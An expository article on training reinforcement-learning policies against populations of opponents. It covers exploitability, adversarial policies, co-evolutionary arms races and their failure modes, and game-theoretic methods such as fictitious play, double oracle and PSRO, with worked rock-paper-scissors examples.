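# Population-Based Training and Adversarial Robustness

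## What does it mean to train against a population, and when is a policy robust?

In machine learning, training against a population means having a program learn to act by facing many opponents instead of one. The program might play a video game, steer a simulated robot while something pushes it off balance, or review code for hidden security holes. Its opponents are usually other programs, which often learn as well. The method is meant to address a recurring problem in which programs that train against a single opponent, or against copies of themselves, get very good but then lose to a new opponent trained only to beat them.

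The hope behind training against a population is that a policy (the rule by which a program chooses its actions) that has faced many different, adapting opponents will withstand an opponent it has never met. Some researchers treat this as more or less settled. *COvolve* (2026), which describes a system that evolves policies and training environments against each other, says that a diverse population "provides robustness against various opponent strategies and reduces exploitability". *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) is more careful and calls the claim a conjecture. Earlier defences had protected a policy against one particular attacker but left it vulnerable to the next, and Czempin and Gleave suspected that the policy had met too few kinds of attacker. Before anyone can test the claim, its terms need precise definitions, especially "never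 met".

### Policies, games and best responses

A policy maps an agent's observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. As Ding (2026) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies what the agent should want and leaves open how it should behave. The designer then gets whatever policy scored well in training, and the procedure does not reward good behaviour in situations that training never produced.

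When the environment contains a second agent, the reward also depends on that agent's policy. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. The policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent is called the best response to that opponent. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because an opponent that never changes is part of the environment.

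The easiest opponent for a learner to obtain is a copy of itself. In self-play, a policy trains against its current version, sometimes with past versions added. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, notes that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can cycle when players have hidden information or move at the same time. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so no move is best. Game theorists call this kind of cycle non-transitivity.

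A player can escape the cycle by randomizing. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy at the start of each game and follows it to the end. In rock-paper-scissors a game is a single move, so this amounts to choosing the move at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players pick each move with probability 1/3.

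An adversarial policy is a policy that an attacker trains against one fixed victim. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* and used it to beat simulated robots that had learned by self-play. Their attacker cannot tamper with the victim's network or sensors and can only control the other body in the game. They hold the victim fixed because engineers who build safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it. This seems right, but it also makes the attacker's task easier than the defender's, since the attacker only has to find a best response to an unchanging policy, while the defender had to learn against an opponent that kept changing.

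### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a best response can gain. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies, π₁ for the first player and π₂ for the second. Write J for the first player's expected score, which is also the second player's expected loss. Then

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

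The first term is the highest score any player 1 can get against π₂, and the second is the lowest score any player 2 can hold π₁ to. Half the gap is the average score of a worst-case opponent that plays half its games in each seat.

Taking a difference matters because many games favour one side. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which neither player sees the other's pieces, the first player always wins at equilibrium, so the second player can lose every game without making a mistake. For equilibrium play in that game, both terms equal 1, so the exploitability is zero.

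Rock-paper-scissors needs no such correction because the two seats are identical. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the same policy plays in both seats. The table shows an opponent's average score for each reply.

| Policy | Reply Rock | Reply Paper | Reply Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 50% Rock, 25% Paper, 25% Scissors | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
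| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a policy that always plays Rock, a new player 1 scores 1 by playing Paper, and a new player 2 who plays Paper holds player 1 to −1. Half of 1 − (−1) is 1, the worst possible value. Paper is also the best reply to the middle policy. It wins half the time, loses a quarter of the time and ties the rest, for an average of 0.25. When the new player is player 2 instead, player 1 averages −0.25, so half the difference is 0.25. Against the uniform mix, every reply averages 0, so the value is 0.

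The uniform mix only breaks even against someone who plays Rock every time. Zero exploitability guarantees that a policy won't lose on average, but not that it will beat anyone. Rudolph and colleagues think it is worth pursuing anyway, partly because in complicated games even policies with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably against the opponents they actually meet.

The definition also assumes a perfect best response. Researchers can compute one in small and medium-sized games. In larger games, they train an attacker and treat its winnings as a lower bound on what a perfect best response would win.

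### Average scores, strange conditions and deliberate attack

People use "robust" for at least three different achievements, and a policy can have one without the others.

Average performance against a population can hide how exploitable a policy is. Suppose a tester keeps a pool of three opponents, one for each move in rock-paper-scissors. Always Rock ties one, loses to one and beats one, for an average of zero. The uniform mix also averages zero, so the average doesn't distinguish the most exploitable policy in the game from the least exploitable one. The same problem occurs in robotics, where engineers often train policies with domain randomization, running simulations whose physical parameters, such as friction or mass, are drawn at random from a chosen range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) points out that a policy with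 a good average over that range may do badly on some settings in order to do better on others. It is therefore useful to check what a reported "robustness" score measures. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), the "robustness metric" is an average return across parameter settings, although the researchers also run a separate final test in which they freeze the policy and optimize a new worst-case adversary against it.

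Testing a policy in unfamiliar conditions is different from testing it against an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues train a robot controller against adversaries that add their own actions to the robot's, then change the robot's mass and the friction of its surroundings by amounts those adversaries mostly could not imitate. A controller that copes has generalized beyond its training, but nobody chose those changes to hurt that controller in particular. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses "robust" to cover unseen environments, unseen co-players and adversarial inputs. That breadth is a reasonable ambition for a research programme, but using the word this way to describe a test result obscures the important question of whether the conditions were chosen to make that policy fail.

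Gleave and colleagues tested whether their adversaries won merely because the victims had never seen such strange behavior. They entered two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. In sumo wrestling, and in a game where one humanoid tries to run past another, these opponents won less than 1% of the time. In the running game, the trained adversary, which also spent its time on the floor, won 86% of the time. In a penalty shootout, however, the random and motionless opponents won between 30% and 50% of the time. Most of the victims could therefore handle strange behavior well, unless an optimizer had selected it to beat them.

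An adaptive attack is constructed after a defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the agreed threat model (the list of things an attacker may know and do). The term comes from security, and this standard definition appears in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers. A defence must still survive older attacks, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this "necessary but not sufficient". The standard cautionary example comes from Go programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences, some of which stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

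"Adaptive" has two meanings here. An opponent that adapts during training changes while the defender can still respond, whereas an adaptive attack comes after the defender has stopped learning. A policy can hold up against adapting opponents through years of simulated play and still lose to the first attacker who trains against the finished policy. Only an attack of this second kind tests the strong claim that the policy is robust.

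Robustness is usually a matter of degree. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose, among other measures, training-compute robustness, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to produce an adversary that wins. By this measure, a policy is more robust if its flaw takes more computation to find, even though a perfect best response would exploit any such flaw.

### Size, diversity and adaptation

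A population is a set of separate policies that researchers keep during training and use as opponents, learners or both. Its size, whether its members differ, and whether they keep learning are separate properties, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

Start with a hundred opponents that all play Rock. The population is large, and a learner that faces it will settle on always Paper, with an exploitability of 1. Now replace them with three fixed opponents, one per move, and draw among them with equal chance. No population could cover this game better. Yet every policy scores exactly zero against it, so training gives the learner no reason to abandon whatever it started with, always Rock included. Finally, let the three opponents learn. If the learner leans towards Rock, an opponent can profit by moving to Paper, and the learner starts to lose until it leans back. Adaptation supplies the pressure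 that coverage alone did not. (Pressure is not the same as arrival. The two sides may also chase each other round the cycle forever.)

In practice, experiments tend to set the population's size and rely on random initialization for diversity. Vinitsky and colleagues start their adversaries from different random weights and add no explicit term to make them differ. Czempin and Gleave use up to 80 opponents with the same architecture and objective, which differ only in the random seed that initializes their networks, so they vary the population's size even though their conjecture was about diversity. Comparing population sizes can also be misleading, because size can affect how much training each adversary gets. Vinitsky and colleagues draw one adversary per episode and update only that one, so each adversary in a larger population gets less training. Czempin and Gleave avoid this problem by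 giving every opponent as many training steps as the defender, but with n opponents, training then takes n + 1 times as many steps as the defender alone would need.

Adaptation also comes in degrees. The usual argument for it is that policies trained against static or scripted opponents overfit to a narrow set of behaviours. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, repeats this argument. In full co-evolution, all sides keep learning, and each side's success depends on what the others have become. Self-play with saved past copies is only partly adaptive because the copies stay frozen. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is also partly adaptive. It repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of the existing policies and adds it to the population. Each new policy adapts to that mixture once and then stops learning; afterwards only its weight in the mixture changes.

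In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train some language models to hide weaknesses in code and others to find them. Unusually, they ask separately whether the defender needs an attacker that adapts and whether a population helps when the budget for checking exploits stays the same.

They also keep four attackers and four defenders, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues and Czempin and Gleave train a single defender against many attackers. Adding attackers broadens the experience of the one policy that will be deployed. With many defenders, someone has to choose what to deploy, and the guarantee may not hold for that choice. For example, a population of three rock-paper-scissors players, one per move, forms the uniform mix if a player is drawn at random for every game, and its exploitability is 0. If only one of the players is deployed, the exploitability is 1.

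### Two meanings of "population based training"

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) uses the name for a way of tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm, such as how large a step it takes at each update. The method trains many models side by side, each with its own settings, and periodically compares their scores. If a model lags, the method replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one (a step called "exploit", which is unrelated to exploitability), then randomly alters the copied settings ("explore") and resumes training. The result is one good model and a schedule of settings that changed during training. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, classifies the method as online hyperparameter optimization. The name is misleading because the models in this population never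 play each other. One of the original applications was English-to-German translation, which involves no opponent.

A year later the same laboratory, DeepMind, combined the two ideas. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a video game. The agents served as each other's teammates and opponents, and the same 30 also went through the copying and altering that tuned their settings and internal rewards. The meaning of the name later shifted, and Murphy uses "population based training" to mean training against a population of different policies, citing the Capture the Flag work.

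The two uses can conflict. Tuning copies the winners, which makes a population more alike, while training against many opponents is supposed to benefit from their differences. Pahwa and colleagues also replace the weakest members of their population at intervals, a step they trace to the 2017 method, but they guard against the conflict by counting a policy's distance from its nearest peer as part of its fitness. Czempin and Gleave use the phrase "population-based training" in their title and present their method as a variation on the 2017 one, but their procedure copies no winners and alters no settings. It alternates between training the opponents against a fixed defender and training the defender against all the opponents, which are then held fixed.

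## Why do co-evolutionary arms races stall?

Both the hope that two adapting sides will push each other to improve and the doubt that they will come from biology. In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that long-established species are as likely to go extinct as new ones. However well a species adapts, its competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so it never gets safely ahead. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. In *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described how the same pressure can build up elaborate adaptations on both sides. They also pointed out that the two sides rarely have equal stakes, since a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses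 a meal.

Computer scientists who borrowed these ideas wanted the arms race. Often they got the Red Queen.

### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, reported the early success that made co-evolution popular in computing. The task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that puts any list of numbers in order, using as few steps as possible. Each step, called an exchange, compares the numbers at two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For lists of 16 numbers, the best human design in 1962 had 65 exchanges, and its inventors conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record when Hillis began.

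Hillis first tried ordinary simulated evolution. A computer held 65,536 networks on a grid and scored each one by the share of sample lists that it sorted correctly. The worse half died out, and the rest bred with their neighbours, with occasional random changes. The networks even had a head start, because they all began with the 32 exchanges that open most of the best designs. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network still needed 65 exchanges. (Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, a thesis on how co-evolution fails, puts the figure at 64, but Hillis's own paper has 65.)

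Once a fairly good network had spread, almost any small change made it worse, so the population stopped improving. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations, nearly every network passed nearly all of them, so the scores hardly separated good networks from mediocre ones.

Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 test lists. A parasite scored a point for each list that the network at the same spot on the grid failed to sort, while the networks, or "hosts", gained by sorting them. When many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it spread, and networks with the flaw scored lower. Populations with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but those with parasites kept changing for tens of thousands. The best network evolved with parasites used 61 exchanges, one more than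 the record.

It is less clear that the tests had to evolve. Hillis also tried varying them over time and across the grid, but he described in detail only the version in which they evolved. The paper therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from evolving the tests and how much would have come from simply varying them.

Hillis could also check progress from outside the arms race, which most arms races don't allow. A sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to show whether a 16-input network works.

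### Winning every round without improving

Without such a check, a population can win at every step and still get worse. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, showed this with simple games in which it is obvious which player is better. In one, each player is a pair of numbers, and higher numbers are better. The game compares two players only on the number where they are closest, and the higher one wins. The table shows three players that form a cycle under this rule.

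| Player | First number | Second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Beats C, by 10 to 7 on the first number |
| B | 11 | 5 | Beats A, by 11 to 10 on the first number |
| C | 7 | 6 | Beats B, by 6 to 5 on the second number |

A learner that starts at A can move to B and then to C, beating its latest opponent each time. But C is worse than A on both numbers and loses to it, so the learner can now win by returning to A. Watson and Pollack say that such a population "chases its own tail".

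Cycles of this kind also occur in nature. Cartlidge cites field studies of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Aggressive orange-throated males overpower blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated males. The frequencies of the three types rose and fell over six years.

Limited resources can produce a different sort of cycle. In an example from Dawkins and Krebs, prey grow too big for predators to swallow, and predators grow to match. Growth uses up resources, so eventually one side can't keep up. Its size then brings it no benefit, so it quickly shrinks. If the other side later shrinks too, the race can start again.

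Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, distinguish three kinds of progress that are easy to confuse. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against the opponents one's ancestors faced, and global progress means doing better against every possible opponent. The moves from A to B to C are only local progress. Someone who wants a robust policy wants global progress, but natural selection, like most training algorithms, rewards only local progress.

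This makes an arms race hard to monitor. If a defender wins half its games at the start of training and half at the end, both sides may have improved, neither may have changed, or both may have got worse. Cartlidge compares the problem to school examinations in England and Wales, where A-level pass rates had risen for 21 years in a row. If the exams change along with the teaching, the pass rate can't show whether students got better or exams got easier. Cartlidge suggests giving a small group of students the same secret exam every year.

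Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders in the mid-1990s, had no fixed test for measuring progress. They saved the best individual from each generation and played it against the best opponent from every earlier generation. They drew the results as a grid of shaded squares, known as a CIAO plot (for "current individual against ancestral opponent"). Steady progress appears as a smooth change of shade, and cycling appears as diagonal bands. The plot improves on a graph of win rates, but Cartlidge found that it can be ambiguous and advises using it alongside other measures. It also covers only opponents from the same run, so it can show historical progress but not global progress.

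Researchers still face the same difficulty. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) note in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that one side's score can rise because that side is strong or because the other is weak. They compare versions of their algorithm by making the populations that each version produced play one another. This is fairer than comparing separate scores, but it leaves out any opponent that none of the versions discovered.

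Two populations can also have even scores because they are cooperating instead of competing. Imagine two populations of chess players who take turns at White. If everyone deliberately loses as Black, everyone still wins half their games, just as they would if they all played well. Cartlidge calls this mediocre stability, and in 2004 knew of no technique designed specifically to prevent it.

### Forgetting and the price of memory

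Some cycles come from the rules of the game, as in rock-paper-scissors. Others come from forgetting. Suppose a population of tennis players learns to return left-handed serves, and all the left-handed opponents die out. A mutation that ruins the return no longer lowers fitness, so it can spread by chance. When a left-hander reappears, it wins easily, and the population has to relearn the return.

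The obvious remedy is to keep old opponents. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved pursuing and fleeing robots, tested each new individual against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's "hall of fame", described in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), keeps the best individual from every generation, and newcomers play a sample of these champions as well as current opponents.

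Watson and Pollack's game shows why a hall of fame should help. If A stays in it, C no longer looks like an improvement, because C beats B but loses to A. A player with the numbers 12 and 11 beats both A and B, and it is better than A on both numbers. Keeping A therefore favors players that improve overall over those that only beat their current opponent. Saving past players can't do this in rock-paper-scissors, where no single move is best, so methods such as PSRO calculate a mixture of the saved policies instead.

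Keeping past champions as opponents can also stall an arms race. After a thousand generations, the hall of fame holds a thousand champions, only one of them new. Selection then depends almost entirely on fixed opponents, and the arms race turns back into the kind of static test that Hillis was trying to escape. Miconi and Channon call this ossification.

They also report that, in Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors. In the more complex experiments, however, these robots lost more often than they won against robots evolved without one. The hall of fame had produced more historical progress, but apparently less of the kind that carries over to unfamiliar opponents.

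Björn Olsson proposed a more selective archive, which stays small because it admits an individual only if it beats every current and archived opponent. Olsson's method also freezes one side until the other has produced such an individual, so the side with the harder task gets more generations to catch up.

Rosin and Belew's other main remedy, competitive fitness sharing, protects rare skills among the individuals that are still evolving. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the players that beat it. Suppose nine of ten players beat the same four opponents, and the tenth beats only a fifth opponent. Each of the nine earns four-ninths of a point, and the tenth earns a whole point. Counting wins would have eliminated the tenth player, the only one that can beat the fifth opponent. Fitness sharing keeps that skill in the population, but the player eventually chosen for use may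 not have it.

### When one side wins everything

An arms race can also stall when one side gets too far ahead, which is called disengagement. If every attacker beats every defender, all the defenders score zero and all the attackers get the maximum score, so the scores can't be used to select among the defenders or among the attackers. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning when every game ends in the same defeat, because no action earns more reward than any other.

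Cartlidge demonstrated it with the simplest of Watson and Pollack's games. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and whoever has more ones wins. Two populations of 25, hosts and parasites, began with all zeros, and each individual played five random opponents per generation. To give the parasites an advantage, Cartlidge biased their mutations so that mutated digits became ones three times out of four, compared with half the time for the hosts.

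In a typical run, both populations improved at first, and then the parasites pulled ahead. For about 250 generations every parasite beat every host. This left no selection, so random mutation moved the hosts back towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75, and both populations lost skill. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' bias to nine in ten, the populations separated within 50 generations and stayed apart.

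One remedy is to limit how much a side gains by winning. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002) gave parasites their highest score when the hosts still won a quarter of the contests. The title refers to how a cold spreads better if its host is well enough to go out. In their version of the counting game, the limit kept either side from outclassing the other, and both performed better than when parasites were rewarded for every win. In Cartlidge's later experiments with the nine-in-ten bias, the limit worked if it applied from the start but had no effect if it was introduced after one side had outclassed the other.

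Cartlidge and Bullock also tested the limit on sorting networks for 13 numbers, with 30 runs per condition. It clearly improved the networks when each population had 25 members, but the benefit shrank at 50 and again at 100. They think this is because a large population is less likely to contain only losers. Two populations with one member each are always disengaged. If so, a larger population helps somewhat even without the limit. Cartlidge and Bullock call the sorting results suggestive rather than conclusive, because sorting networks are too complicated for them to trace the cause.

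The drawback of the limit is that parasites put less pressure on their hosts, and Cartlidge found that the populations could settle into a close contest some way short of the best possible play. Rosin's milder version, the "phantom parasite", only removes the extra reward for beating the last opponent. In Cartlidge's tests, it prevented less disengagement than the stronger limit when one side had a large advantage.

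Miconi and Channon instead change how players are compared. They set two members of the same population against the same opponent and prefer the one with the better score. Selection can therefore continue even when both lose, because the one that loses by less survives. This requires a game with a margin of victory, and many contests have only a winner and a loser.

Choosing among these remedies is still largely trial and error. Benford and Lehre (2025) note in *CoEAs on impartial combinatorial games* that earlier mathematical results on how long co-evolutionary algorithms take to find a solution covered only three kinds of problem.

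### What happens when only one side learns

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, tested whether both sides need to learn. In the game, four defenders move sideways along one end of a board with ten lanes and try to survive as long as possible. An attacker at the other end spends energy to create units and chooses each unit's lane, speed, health and weapons. Hill trained both sides together for 500 games, repeated this 100 times, and counted how often four tactics appeared. The attacker could flank by sending units down both edges, or form a "tandem" by placing one unit directly behind another. The defenders could spread across the lanes or gather in one. In a second set of runs, one side learned while the other acted at random.

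| Tactic | Share of games, both sides learn | Share of games, only the side using it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker flanks | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker uses a tandem | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders gather | 81.4% | 9.3% |

Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. The attacker used them much less against random defenders, partly because it won sooner, in 14 steps on average compared with 83 when both sides learned. But even per step, it used each tactic only about a quarter as often.

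But the opponents that didn't learn had never been trained. The experiment shows only that an agent learns little from an incompetent opponent, as the work on disengagement would predict. To test whether a competent opponent has to keep adapting, Hill would have had to train an opponent, freeze it, and then train the other side against it.

Survival times in the same study show how relative scores can mislead. Defenders trained against a random attacker lasted 216 steps, compared with 83 for defenders in the arms race, but they were not necessarily better because their attacker was much weaker. Testing each group of defenders against the other group's attacker would have been fairer, but Hill did not report this or any other test against opponents from outside the arms race. Hill's claim that the method makes defenders more robust is therefore still a hypothesis.

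Hill also argues that the arms race prevents forgetting, because the attacker can return to any tactic that the defenders have stopped preparing for. That seems too optimistic, since the attacker gains from returning to an old tactic only if the defenders have at least partly forgotten how to counter it.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the products of an arms race against opponents from outside it. The experiments used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. The last program running wins. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the programs, and a search procedure kept the best programs of several behavioural types.

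Researchers began with an experiment that had no arms race. For each of 294 human-written programs, they ran a 1,000-step search for a program that would beat it. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written programs, but a single specialist, which had learned to deal with one opponent, beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 arms races, each starting from a different human program. In every round, they searched for a program that would do well in a battle against earlier champions, and the winner joined the list of champions. Old champions never changed, so this was a hall of fame without a second evolving population. To measure progress, the researchers matched each champion one-on-one against 317 human programs that had taken no part in the arms races. On average, the share of these programs that a champion beat or tied rose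 over the rounds. One of the stronger champions beat 80% of them.

As Rosin and Belew would have expected, a longer memory reduced cycling. There were 77% fewer three-way cycles when each round used the ten most recent champions as opponents instead of only the latest. Yet the champions became more general even in the runs with the shortest memory, where cycles were common. Those runs still had some memory, though, because every new search started from all the earlier champions.

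The arms races also slowed down. Champions from different runs came to behave more alike, although their code stayed different, and behaviour changed less and less within each run. Kumar and colleagues partly expected the slowdown, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents. Miconi and Channon describe this ossification, but in these runs it did not stop the champions from improving against outsiders.

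The 317 human programs are a much better test than the champions' own ancestors, but nobody wrote them to beat these champions. That matters because, in the experiment with specialists, 1,000 steps of search were enough to match almost any human program. Kumar and colleagues did not run a new search like this against the last champion of a run.

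## Why might many opponents help where one does not?

Archives and fitness sharing were fixes for arms races that had gone wrong. Game theory gives a more basic reason to train against many opponents, which is that in many games no single deterministic opponent can represent the whole threat.

### Wind from either side

Vinitsky and colleagues noticed this problem in research on robot control, where engineers train a controller against an adversary that disturbs the robot. In its general form, the task is to find the best distribution p over controllers against the worst distribution q over adversaries:

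max over p, min over q, of E[ h(θ, ω) ]

Here θ is a controller drawn from p, ω is an adversary drawn from q, and h is the controller's expected score. Most earlier work used one controller and one adversary, solving the narrower problem max_θ min_ω h(θ, ω). This problem may have no equilibrium, just as rock-paper-scissors has none if each player must commit to a single move.

One example is a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary is deterministic, the robot can learn which way the wind blows in each situation and push back by the right amount. Without the wind, the robot still pushes and may fall over.

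Making the adversary random doesn't help much if it uses the standard kind of policy, which draws a new force from a bell curve at every time step. If the curve is narrow, the wind is still predictable, and if it is wide, the gusts cancel out over time. Either way, the adversary can't produce a strong wind that blows from the north for one entire walk and from the south for the next. A population can, because training draws one adversary at the start of each walk and keeps it until the end.

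Some invented scores show how this changes what the robot learns.

| Robot's policy | Wind always from the north | Wind always from the south | Either wind, with equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lean south | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Careful walking looks like wasted effort against one fixed wind, where leaning into the wind is best. But it is the best strategy against the mixture, and it never scores below 0.5 in any wind.

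The robot needs varied attacks more than it needs many adversaries. A single adversary that flipped a coin before each walk and remembered the result would work too. Vinitsky and colleagues expect adversaries to spread out when the robot has several weaknesses, because a robot that has learned to resist one wind can still be vulnerable to another. If the robot has only one weakness, they expect all the adversaries to find it and end up alike.

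### Fictitious play

Using a mixture as the opponent requires choosing its weights. The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In every round, each player treats the proportions of the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these proportions approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

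Suppose both players open rock-paper-scissors with Rock, and keep their current move when another would be equally good. They then play Paper 3 times, Scissors 6 times, Rock 9 times, Paper 12 times, and so on. After 976 games, the proportions are close to one third each, and a player who mixed the moves in those proportions would have an exploitability below 0.03. But each player's next move is completely predictable, so the latest policy alone has an exploitability of 1.

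The proportions can also take a very long time to settle. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this, even when players never face a tie between best responses. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that no fixed power of t gives a rate that holds for every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game in which the distance shrinks only as 1/t^(1/k), and they checked the construction with the proof assistant Lean. Their game for k = 8 has just 76 moves per player, and halving the distance takes about 256 times as many steps. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in games with several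 equilibria, the proportions may also drift among them forever.

These are specially constructed games, and fictitious play often does better. But Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the average will eventually be good, which may not happen within a fixed training budget.

### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives a bad early policy as much weight as a good late one. The double oracle algorithm calculates the weights instead. McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen by sensors an adversary has hidden. The robot can't detect the sensors and must choose its route in advance. There are far too many routes and sensor placements to list every combination, but it is easy to compute the best route against a known mixture of placements, or the best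 placement against a known mixture of routes.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each player a small set of strategies, perhaps only one.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies in their sets.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching every strategy in the full game.
4. Add these best responses to the sets and return to step 2. Stop when neither player can gain from a strategy outside their set.

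In rock-paper-scissors, starting with only Rock on each side, it takes three rounds.

| Round | Each player's set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always Rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Always Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | 0 | No move gains anything, so stop |

When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so their mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. It must eventually stop because the game has finitely many strategies and every round before the last adds at least one new one.

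It often stops long before it has added them all. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues needed about 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game at once took almost two and a half hours, partly because memory ran short.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, extends double oracle to games where nobody can compute an exact best response. Each strategy is now a whole policy, usually a neural network. PSRO repeats the following steps:

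1. Play the saved policies against one another and record their average scores in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of saved policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. Draw its opponent from the other side's mixture at the start of each game, and keep the saved policies frozen.
4. Add the new policies to the population.

Step 2 does not fix the rule, so several older methods are special cases. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which cycles endlessly in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Co-evolution researchers had reached a similar idea in a different way. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, cites the "Nash memory" that Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed in 2003, a method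 that keeps an archive of past individuals and searches for an equilibrium among them.

Equilibrium weights can exclude a saved policy from training. In round 2 of the table, Rock is still in the population but gets no weight, so the next policy trains only against Paper. It learns Scissors, which loses to Rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every saved policy a minimum share of the training games. A small share wouldn't change the result here, because no move beats both Rock and Paper. In a more complex game, a policy may be able to learn to beat the most heavily weighted opponent without losing to older ones.

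### The guarantee covers the mixture

Double oracle's guarantee applies to the final mixture, not to the individual policies in it. In rock-paper-scissors, the last policy added, Scissors, is no more robust than Rock, the policy the algorithm started from. So the theory doesn't directly support the common practice of training one policy against a population and deploying that policy alone. Bighashdel and colleagues say only that training against a diverse population can "potentially" make the resulting policy more robust.

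Against a frozen, even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors, always playing Rock does as well as any other policy. With a slight imbalance, training favours an exploitable policy over the robust uniform mix. If the population plays Scissors 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, always playing Rock scores 0.01, while the uniform mix still scores 0.

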